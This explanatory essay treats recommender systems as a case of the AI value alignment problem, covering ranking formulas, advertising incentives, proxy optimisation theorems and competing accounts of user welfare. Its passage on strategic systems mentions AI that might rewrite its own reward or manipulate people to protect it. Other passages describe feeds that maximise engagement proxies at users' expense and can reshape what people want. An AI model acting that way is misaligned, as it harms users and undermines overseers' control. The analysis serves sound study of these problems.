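# Recommender Systems and the Value Alignment Problem: Can a Platform's Business Objectives Be Aligned with Its Users' Long-Run Interests?

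## How recommender systems work, how they earn money, and what the value alignment problem is

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a particular person from a much larger pool of posts, videos, songs, news stories or products. Amazon built the first widely known one on the internet in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies made them central to their services only in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Recommenders now order the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. A search engine's results are limited by the user's query, but a recommender needs no query, so the company that runs it, the platform, is almost free to choose what each person sees.

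Most large platforms earn their money from advertising or subscriptions, and they train their recommenders to raise metrics that this income depends on. People disagree about whether those metrics also track users' long-run interests. Making recommenders serve those interests is a case of what artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call the value alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system act on the values of the people it acts for.

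### From request to feed

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers and product teams, divides the work of a recommender into four stages. In moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules. Billions of items can remain, far too many to examine closely, so candidate generation uses a fast, rough search to pick out those that might suit the user, typically a few hundred to a few thousand. Ranking then gives each candidate a score. Re-ranking adjusts the resulting order to improve the list as a whole, for instance by preventing one topic from filling the screen.

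X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, with a detailed description of how it works (X (2026)). When someone opens the app, the system loads their recent likes, replies and shares and the list of accounts they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts and searches for others across the rest of the platform. For the wider search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and any from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

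A larger neural network, adapted from the language model Grok-1, then estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. The platform welcomes most of these actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching the video, lingering on the post or following the author. The four unwelcome actions are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

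Such estimates are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts, as Narayanan explains. The main data are records of past behaviour. He calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of over half a million videos. The predictions are still poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent. Over millions of users, though, the estimates are accurate enough to predict which posts will be popular, and with whom.

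A ranking formula turns the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. After a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts, a separate module places the advertisements. Variety has to come from the steps after scoring, because the network scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

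X's current description gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) reports that Twitter published the sizes in March 2023, the first major social media platform to do so. They were in a separate file from the code because engineers change them so often. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reports that a like then counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply 27 times as much.

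Those three weights are enough to show how much hangs on them. Take two posts, with invented probabilities:

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 27 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's new dog | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0114 | 0.0064 |
| Angry claim about a local election | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0290 | 0.0040 |

With a reply weight of 27, the election post ranks well above the dog post. With a weight of 2, the dog post ranks first. The order switches at a weight of exactly 5, where the dog post's lead in likes (0.5 × 0.008) equals the election post's lead in replies (5 × 0.0008). An engineer has changed only the reply weight between the two columns, while users' tastes and the predictions have stayed the same.

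The scores are meaningful only for ranking items. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how people respond to the post and what the system does with those responses. Real formulas are also longer than this one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds more terms, including predictions of how a user would answer a survey question about the item.

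### What a platform maximises

Clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching are all forms of engagement, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an action a user takes on an item. They distinguish it from retention, the user's active choice to return to the platform, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users or by the number of sessions. Retention concerns the user's relationship with the whole service, so it can't be credited to any single post.

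This difference explains why engagement is central to nearly every ranking formula. A company may want revenue, contented users or even a healthier public debate, but none of these goals helps software decide which of 500 posts to show someone. Narayanan points out that there is no good way to measure how one such choice affects any long-run goal, while engagement with every post can be measured within seconds. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its owner wants. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) is a synthesis by researchers from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. It also treats engagement as a proxy, defining it as the set of ordinary user behaviours thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, but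 this correlation is an assumption and can fail.

People who say a platform "maximises engagement" may mean quite different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, and the engineer with the reply weight would encounter all of them.

The weight belongs to the lowest level, the value function, which consists of the quantities in the ranking formula, such as the estimated probability of a click. Before introducing the new weight for everyone, the company tests it on a small group of users, usually for one or two weeks, and compares their clicks, views and content quality with everyone else's. The next level is the launch objective, the measures the company uses to decide whether to ship the change. The level above that is the holdback objective, which the company uses to judge the engineer's team over six to twelve months. During that time, a holdout group of users receives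 none of the team's new features, and the company measures the team's achievement as the difference between that group and other users, for example in daily active users. The highest level consists of the topline objectives of a team or the whole company, such as daily users, revenue or the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

TikTok illustrates two of these levels. Moehring and colleagues report that its key metrics are retention and time spent, while its recommender predicts likes, comments and viewing. So "TikTok maximises retention" and "TikTok maximises likes and watch time" are both fair descriptions, but they describe different levels.

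Ideally, a company would start from retention and compute the weights that produce the most of it. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each must be large and long, so a platform can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Existing usage data are plentiful but misleading, because people who comment a lot may return often simply because they were keen users to begin with, whatever the feed shows them. Companies therefore set the weights partly by guesswork and partly through internal negotiation. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, when a change improves one valued measure, such as the diversity of news sources, but lowers engagement, the teams concerned typically negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. If they keep the change, they may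 set numerical "guardrails" that stop later changes from undoing it.

### Where the money comes from

For a platform that sells advertising, revenue is the product of four quantities:

advertising revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per unit of time × price per advertisement

Multiplying the first three gives the number of advertisements shown, or impressions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports its results in nearly this form. In the third quarter of 2026, its impressions rose by 10 per cent from a year earlier and its average price per advertisement rose by 14 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026). Multiplying 1.10 by 1.14 gives growth in advertising revenue of about 25 per cent. Meta reported growth of 26 per cent, to $63.06 billion, out of total revenue of $64.60 billion.

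For the previous quarter, Meta (2026) reported 14 per cent more advertising impressions than a year earlier but only 3 per cent more daily users. The average daily user therefore saw roughly 11 per cent more advertisements, because they stayed longer, saw more per minute, or both.

A recommender mainly affects the first two factors, by bringing people back and keeping them on the platform. It also affects price indirectly. Moehring and colleagues note that engaged users generate data that help the platform target its advertisements better. They add that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. The incentive to rank by predicted engagement is strong at every point in this chain.

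Yet the formula that ranks posts usually contains no prices. Stray, Halevy and colleagues observe that even services that depend on advertising often use one recommender to pick the content and another, with a different objective, to pick the advertisements. Engagement in the feed is therefore also an imperfect proxy for the company's income.

A subscription service's revenue is its number of subscribers times the price, so an extra hour of viewing adds nothing to it directly. Each subscriber's value depends on how long they keep paying. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and, at $10 a month, brings in $200. Cutting cancellations to 4 per cent extends the average to 25 months and raises the total to $250. The service must therefore maximise retention, but Stray, Halevy and colleagues remark that current recommenders struggle with this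 kind of long-term outcome. In practice, streaming companies too must rank films using something they can observe immediately.

Under either model, the platform mediates between users and other groups it also has to satisfy. On Spotify, artists and listeners must both find the matches worthwhile or neither will stay. Advertisers want users' attention, but they also want their ads to appear next to content that does not embarrass them. Creators notice which content ranks well and make more of it, so changing the ranking weights alters what people post as well as what they see. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), three researchers at Google, argue that most major recommenders ignore these interactions and optimise each user's recommendations separately and short-sightedly, which significantly reduces the value they create for users over time. Recommendations can also affect people who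 are not customers of any kind, such as the residents of a quiet street that fills with traffic because driving directions send motorists down it to save four minutes.

### The value alignment problem

Economists call someone who acts for another an agent, and the person or organisation they act for the principal. An employee is an agent of the employer, and a lawyer is an agent of the client. The same terms apply to AI systems, as does the problem that instructions never cover everything the principal cares about. A human agent can often fill the gaps with common sense, but a ranking formula gives no weight to anything its designers leave out. Early recommenders were trained to show people what they were most likely to click on, so they favoured items with enticing headlines and little substance.

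In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) define the value alignment problem as that of making an AI system behave in line with the values of its principal. Their version for recommenders, the "recommender alignment problem", has three principals instead of one, because recommendations must serve the goals of users, the system's designers and society at large. The paper acknowledges, however, that most real systems must trade the interests of users, sellers and operators against one another. A feed can therefore fall short because its metrics don't capture what the company wants, or because the company wants something other than what is good for its users.

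Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier made a narrower case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort does the most good. They complained that the most popular recommenders pursued metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They used "alignment" to mean alignment with users alone, which required serving what people would want if they had more information and more time to think, rather than what they want in the moment. They were drawn to the problem partly because they expected lessons from recommenders, which already had billions of users and gave quick feedback, to carry over to the alignment of far more capable AI. The essay opened with a list of harms, from addiction to political radicalisation, but in 2021 they added a note conceding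 that the evidence tying such harms directly to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

In the essay, Vendrov and Nixon also asked why, if aligned recommenders would make users better off, no company had already built them and profited. They considered three explanations: such systems are not worth much money, they are very hard to build, or the necessary research is a public good that every company would rather leave to someone else. They settled on a mixture of the last two. On that view, the obstacle is mostly technical, and companies will adopt aligned recommenders unprompted once someone shows that they are practical and profitable. Vendrov and Nixon estimated a chance of about 30 per cent that their model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

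## In what sense a recommender is misaligned, and with whom

Whether companies will adopt aligned recommenders unprompted, as Vendrov and Nixon hope, depends on which of two gaps makes today's feeds fall short. The measurement gap is between what a platform wants and what its metrics capture, and the incentive gap is between what the platform wants and what is good for its users. Either gap can exist without the other, and better metrics can narrow only the measurement gap.

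### Two gaps

Some critics of recommenders focus mainly on the measurement gap. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, warn that engagement may be far from any notion of value worth optimising, and their method starts by asking designers what they value. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls the mismatch "functional, not intended". The system works as designed but learns from clicks and views, which reflect quick reactions more than considered judgement.

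To isolate this gap, imagine a public library that runs a free film service and wants only for its members to enjoy what they watch. It can't observe enjoyment, so it counts how often they pick a film. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, analyse a model that fits this case. On each visit the system shows two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so if p is 1 per cent, one user in a hundred values them at 99. A random term makes choices vary from visit to visit.

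When p is small enough, the system gets the most picks by always showing only popular items, so it never identifies the users who love niche ones. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan. If each visit counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the second policy loses 0.12 per cent of engagement and raises average utility by 53 per cent. The two figures differ so much because engagement counts every pick equally, whether the film was passable or the best of the year. All of the gain goes to the few fans, while the other users have a slightly worse choice for a while. Still, the library would be failing its members even without a conflict of interest, and a company that cared only about engagement would lose little by switching.

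Meta's scam advertisements are an example of the opposite kind. Reuters described internal Meta documents in reporting collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Its software estimated the probability that each advertiser was a fraudster. Meta banned those with a probability of at least 95 per cent and charged other suspects higher prices. According to the documents, the team that vetted advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, about $135 million. Another team had cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads, from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded that team, and by mid-2025 the share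 was back up to about 16 per cent.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15 per cent was a projection and not a hard limit, and that the China team was always temporary. It added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. But if the documents are accurate, Meta had a rough measure of the harm, had found ways to reduce it, and weighed them against the revenue they would cost, so ignorance was not the main obstacle.

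The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes a similar allegation about Amazon's search results. According to Fortune (2023), the complaint describes a meeting at which Jeff Bezos told executives to "accept more defects", meaning ads with little or no relevance to the search, because they brought in more than the worse shopping experience cost. Digiday reports that the FTC also alleges Amazon's engineers found that slightly fewer customers bought something in the short term when the ads were prominent. If these allegations are right, a system that fills the page with such ads does exactly what its owner wants while making the service worse for users.

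### Who the principal is

Calling a recommender misaligned requires saying with whom. One test is who gives the instructions, which makes the company the principal. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts live recommenders at Meta. The operator sets the objective and the budget. The paper uses engagement as the objective, though it notes that the method would work with any other. Another test is whom the service claims to be for. The name "For You" encourages people to think of a feed as their agent, even though they have almost no way to instruct it.

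In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) measures success separately for the recommender, its users and society. In his simulation, people on a network play a game in which each gains by cheating but all do better if nobody cheats, and the recommender suggests new partners. Engagement is the number of times people change partners. Since they look for a new partner only when the present one cheats, a recommender that maximises engagement can benefit from continued cheating. Such recommenders generally left the simulated society worse off than recommenders trained to promote cooperation.

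Advertisers pay the platform, but that does not make them the principal for whom its software acts. This holds whether or not the FTC is right in a separate complaint, which alleges that for more than seven years Amazon covertly raised the prices that over a million brands and sellers paid in its advertising auctions. Amazon denies any deception and says that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid.

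Making the user the only principal would remove the incentive gap but not the measurement gap. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers a user who asks their own AI agent to buy "a reliable laptop for work". The agent might choose the cheapest laptop with decent reviews, even though the user also cared about weight, looks and brand but hadn't said so.

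### What a contract leaves out

Lawyers and economists know this difficulty from contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that tells a learning system how good each outcome is. An ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but nobody can write one. People fail to foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a question open because they expect to know more later. Designers of reward functions also overlook side effects and run out of time, and they may want things that no known method can teach a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

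Contracts nevertheless work fairly well, because much of what governs the agent's behavior isn't written in them. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and there is a vase in its path. The robot knocks it over, since its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human mover's contract doesn't cover them either, but the mover walks around the vase. The agreement has an implied term under the law, so a mover who broke the vase might have to pay for the damage. They might also lose the job or their good reputation, and would probably feel ashamed.

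A newspaper editor who earns a bonus for every click still has reasons not to fill a teenager's front page with starvation diets. Colleagues would object, the publisher might fire the editor, and most editors would balk long before that. A ranking system trained on the same clicks has no job, reputation or conscience to restrain it. Courts, regulators and angry advertisers can punish the company, but the ranking changes only when someone turns that pressure into a weight, a filter or a rule.

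Rules can also fail to cover conduct they were meant to prevent. According to the reporting honoured by the Pulitzer Prizes, Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke the company's policies, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A human agent who followed only the letter of the rules would soon be in trouble.

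Today's language models are far better than the systems of 2018 at identifying what a rule is meant to achieve, but they can apply that ability to a feed only as far as their instructions allow. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses Google's Gemini models to redesign its ranking software. The models' instructions list the metrics to raise, in order of importance, and limit how far certain others may move. These instructions are also a contract and can be incomplete in the same way.

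Economists have studied two remedies that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply to AI. In the first, an owner who cannot specify what a manager should do sells the manager the firm, so that the manager bears all the consequences. For Facebook's feed, this would mean training it on everything the company cares about, including users' and advertisers' satisfaction. That would close the measurement gap but not the incentive gap, because the feed would then be optimized entirely for the company's interests. The second remedy is to weaken incentives tied to what is easy to measure. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, since the reward draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. By the same logic, a platform might do well to give clicks less weight than its data could support.

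### How a proxy can help first and harm later

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how much harm can result from leaving things out of a machine's objective. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually more of one attribute means less of another. The principal can describe only J of the attributes to the machine, where J is less than L, and the machine maximizes a proxy built from those J. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

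In a toy case, a is the share of a feed that goes to posts people click on, and b is the share that goes to something the metric misses, such as news from close friends.

utility = √a + √b, with a + b = 1

The square roots mean that each extra slice of either kind adds less than the last. The proxy counts only a.

| a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
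| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The proxy rises in every row. Utility rises with it up to a = 0.5, so an engineer who checked in that range would find clicks a good guide to what users value. Utility then falls, and at 0.9 it is back to its starting value. The last step, to 1.0, lowers it by another 0.26, which is more than the 0.15 it had gained at its peak. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

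Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy that the machine maximises. If the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the machine shifts resources to the first two, utility rises until it reaches 20, with all four at 5. If the omitted two then fall to zero, the others reach about 7.1 each and utility drops to 14.1, lower than at the start. In the paper's simulations, optimisation eventually did net harm whichever two attributes the proxy included.

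Their main theorem is stronger. Under two conditions, optimisation can push utility below any given level. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) This tends to hold when attributes bring diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The toy case fails this second condition, since b cannot go below zero and utility never drops below 1. Real feeds may fail it in part, because someone who can close the app has some protection against unlimited losses, although the people around them may not.

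The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, but platforms often change their ranking weights. In the model, a principal who keeps replacing the proxy with the attributes that currently matter most can secure steady improvement, provided the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. The second condition may be getting harder to meet. Wang and colleagues report that their agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for human engineers, and the agent that Azhar and colleagues describe resets Meta's system every three days. YouTube's agents can also revise the proxy, but they judge their revisions by the company's own metrics, so the proxy still omits whatever those metrics omit.

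A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the machine must then spend a very long time in another state. It gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step, so it never reaches the goal. Similarly, a dating app whose recommender was rewarded for every exchange of messages might keep people messaging when they would rather meet.

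### The argument and two objections

These points can be combined into an argument that recommenders are a case of the general problem:

1. A recommender chooses items so as to raise a score that its designers have specified.
2. The score leaves out some of what matters to the people on whose behalf the recommender is supposed to act.
3. Attention and screen space are limited, so raising the score far enough takes something away from what it leaves out.
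4. The recommender has no sense of implied terms, no reputation and no conscience that would make it stop.
5. An AI system that pursues a specified objective at the expense of what its principals value, with nothing of its own to correct it, is a case of the value alignment problem.
6. Therefore, recommenders are a case of the value alignment problem.

Premise 2 holds whether the principal is the company or the user. Although YouTube's engineers can draw on about a hundred signals and combinations of signals, including watch time and survey answers, Wang and colleagues describe an "alignment gap" between what the engineers train on and long-term user satisfaction. Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Real platforms may never go "far enough", and in the toy case a feed at a = 0.3 is still getting better. The argument therefore identifies the kind of problem recommenders pose, but it can't establish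 that their users are worse off today.

Sceptics may object that the fault lies in ordinary corporate incentives. Tabloids used lurid headlines to sell papers long before machine learning, and if Amazon did accept more defects, its executives made that decision. On this view, "misalignment" is an inflated term for putting profit before customers, and regulators and courts should remedy it.

This objection is largely right about the incentive gap, and some alignment researchers agree. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They trace how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommender, daily active users in the company and quarterly revenue in the market. They want to align institutions and AI systems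 together. But the objection doesn't apply to the library, which has no profit motive, or to the shopper whose own agent buys the wrong laptop. It also overlooks what the software adds. According to Reuters's documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. This can happen without any manager deciding on it, because it follows from a general instruction to match ads to people's interests.

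The objection does expose a danger in treating alignment as a purely technical problem. Suppose the platform in the toy case earns money only from a, and its predictions are too poor to get past 0.5. Its users are then as well off as they can be, and better predictions would make them worse off by moving them towards 1.0. When the incentive gap is wide, closing the measurement gap can make users worse off. The unprompted adoption that Vendrov and Nixon hope for would therefore reliably benefit users only if the incentive gap is small.

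Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not require the machine to plan, so it can apply to a recommender that only predicts clicks. This answers the other objection, that alignment researchers worry about machines that plan, hide their aims and resist being switched off. The theorem does require something to keep raising the proxy, and on a platform the engineers do much of this by keeping the changes that improve the metrics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" whenever its stated reward differs from what people value, because each side then does well by its own standard at the other's expense. They reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people to protect those rewards.

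Recommenders also now do more than predict the next click. The system that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains software to maximise reward over time. It estimates the long-term value of each possible ranking, using a reward built from what users do over a whole session. AI agents now rewrite that reward. Wang and colleagues report that one agent added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content, which raised the main metric for that part of the site by 0.17 per cent. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the results.

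None of this amounts to hiding aims or resisting shutdown, so the objection still partly applies to Vendrov and Nixon's expectation that lessons from feeds will carry over to far more capable AI. But the change already matters for users, because a system that maximises reward over time can increase that reward by changing what people want as well as by predicting it.

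## What a user's long-run interests are

If a feed can change what people want, a platform can't show that it serves them just by giving them what they want. The phrase is ambiguous even when wants stay fixed. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Researchers usually say that a recommender estimates people's preferences and finds items to match, which implies that people are better off when they get what they prefer. There are at least four standards by which to judge that:

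| Standard | What is good for a user | What a platform would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | What they choose | Clicks, viewing and return visits, and the options they passed over |
| Stated preference | What they say they want | Survey answers and settings |
| Reflective preference | What they would want after informed and unhurried thought | Considered judgements, or good predictions of them |
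| Well-being | A life that goes well, whatever they prefer | Mood, sleep, health and friendships, and how these would have gone without the feed |

The standards lead to different conclusions in three cases. A woman with an early shift watches short videos until 2 a.m. and regrets it when the alarm goes off. A man enjoys posts that ridicule the party he votes against and, having thought about it, is glad he does. A fourteen-year-old boy had no interest in bodybuilding until his feed began showing clips of it, and now he watches them every day.

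### The case for trusting choice

By the standard of revealed preference, all three are getting what is good for them. The usual defence of this standard is that people know their own lives better than any engineer or economist. The standard also suits platforms because they already record behaviour. But a choice shows only that someone preferred an item to whatever else was on offer.

The late-night viewer looks like a counterexample, since she seems to be in the grip of a habit. But Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts follow a consistent plan that takes the future into account. In their model, a person's utility depends on present consumption, c, and on a stock, S, that past consumption has built up:

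rate of change of S = c − δS

Here δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers the person's later utility or earnings, and a rational person counts that loss as part of the price. A video may be free, but its full price includes tomorrow's tiredness. Someone is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, which happens when

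(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

The term σ is how steeply the person discounts the future, α_cS is how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of consuming more, and −α_SS is how fast the stock's effect worsens as the stock grows. People who care little about the future are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

Becker and Murphy's best evidence comes from smoking. They cite an estimate that by 1975, 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on the dangers, cigarette consumption per person was down by 34 per cent. Smoking rates fell by over a third in the same period among men aged 21 to 24, who could expect to wait decades for the worst effects. Many smokers therefore do respond to distant harms. That doesn't show that those who kept smoking chose well, and Becker and Murphy allow that they may have been more short-sighted than those who quit. Under their definition, even someone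 who gives the future no weight can be rational. They also hold that addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them, but this follows from the assumption that addicts maximise their own utility, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

Whether the theory fits the viewer depends on what she would choose when away from the feed. Suppose staying up with the videos is worth 5 to her at midnight, and a full night's sleep is worth 8 the next day. A steady discounter halves something's value for each period of delay, counting 6 p.m. to midnight as one period and midnight to the next day as another. A present-biased person halves the value of anything delayed only once, however long the delay.

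| | Judged at 6 p.m. | Judged at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discounter | Videos 2.5, sleep 2 | Videos 5, sleep 4 |
| Present-biased person | Videos 2.5, sleep 4 | Videos 5, sleep 4 |

The steady discounter and the present-biased person both stay up, and the platform's records of them are identical. The steady discounter planned to stay up, like the addicts in Becker and Murphy's model, whereas the present-biased person planned to stop and at 6 p.m. would gladly have let someone lock her phone at midnight. Regret the next morning is weak evidence of present bias, because by then the pleasure is over and both are tired. A time limit that a user sets in the afternoon and overrides at night is much better evidence.

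Becker and Murphy suppose that events in a person's life can add directly to the stock, and that a temporary spell of stress or peer pressure can hook a rational person permanently. A few weeks of bodybuilding clips might do the same to the teenager. Each of his later choices would then be the best one open to him, given the stock he has. But if the habit is harmful, he would have been better off with a smaller stock, so the clips made him worse off. It is therefore consistent to accept that the teenager always chose well and still object to what the platform did.

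### When a person's choices conflict

If the viewer is present-biased, revealed preference gives two answers, because she chooses sleep at 6 p.m. and videos at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2009, show how to base welfare on choice even so. They separate the options a person faces, X, from the conditions of the choice, d, such as its timing or the way someone presents the options. These conditions may sway the person, but they are not part of what the person gets. The rule is then:

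x is better than y if the person never chooses y in any relevant situation (X, d) that offers both.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never circular, and that any other rule that never overrules a choice draws fewer distinctions. If the man who enjoys hostile posts picks them over milder ones morning and night, they are better for him by this ranking. For the viewer, neither option ranks above the other. One might trust her 6 p.m. choice because she makes it free of temptation, or her midnight choice because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which one to trust. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer in advance, as far from the videos as she is at 6 p.m. Counting how often she makes each choice doesn't help either, because she may open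 the app every night and set a limit once a year, and the limit may still be the wiser choice.

To get further, someone has to decide that certain choices don't count as evidence of a person's interests. Bernheim and Rangel accept this where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, but their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. In earlier work on addiction, the two economists argued that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward in the presence of cues linked to the drug, so choices made near those cues are a poor guide to welfare. Whether an endless feed has a similar effect on viewers is an empirical question, and the fact that someone watched for longer than she intended isn't enough to answer it.

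Bernheim and Rangel also suggest that young children's decisions are inherently suspect, and that the choices of similar people with sound judgement could be used instead. But a fourteen-year-old boy is not a young child, and the same feed may have shaped the tastes of the people most like him.

### What people say, and what they would say on reflection

A platform could ask users what they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) describes the wishes people express through settings and controls as the most accurate data available on many platforms. Only a fraction of users use these tools, so the platform has to rely instead on surveys, the accounts people follow, or predictions about the many users who don't answer based on the few who do.

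Asking her also reproduces the conflict in her choices, since she may request fewer videos at 6 p.m. and more at midnight. The man may deny enjoying the hostile posts because he wants to look fair-minded. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this kind of bias by having 20 young Americans design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants prioritized values such as accuracy and diversity, and adjusted the feed to the person's relationships and circumstances. But a feed designed for someone else partly reflects what its designer thinks people ought to see, which is different from what the designer would benefit from seeing. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that respondents may also answer strategically if they know that their answers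 affect the ranking.

Vendrov and Nixon set a reflective standard for aligned recommenders. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish reflective preferences from stated ones because people often can't produce reflective preferences on demand and have to work them out as they go. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts prompts users to do this while they scroll. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference for avoiding video games. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received the prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. The prompted group wanted to see about 49 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 per cent for the other group.

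So people will revise their preferences if it takes little effort. But the software suggests some of those preferences, and a user who accepts a suggestion may have thought it over or may just be agreeing. The figures also measure how well the feed matched users' wishes, not whether their lives improved.

No platform can observe what someone would want with full information and unlimited time, so it must decide how much information and time is enough. Edelman and colleagues object that a theory of preferences can't settle this, and that anyone who corrects preferences for bias or ignorance has to bring in values from elsewhere. They are right, but the objection matters less for the viewer, who already knows how she will feel at 7 a.m., and for the man, who has done his thinking. It matters more for the teenager, who would be reflecting with tastes and role models that came from the feed.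 He might still endorse bodybuilding at thirty, but if he had never seen the clips, he might endorse football just as sincerely.

### Well-being

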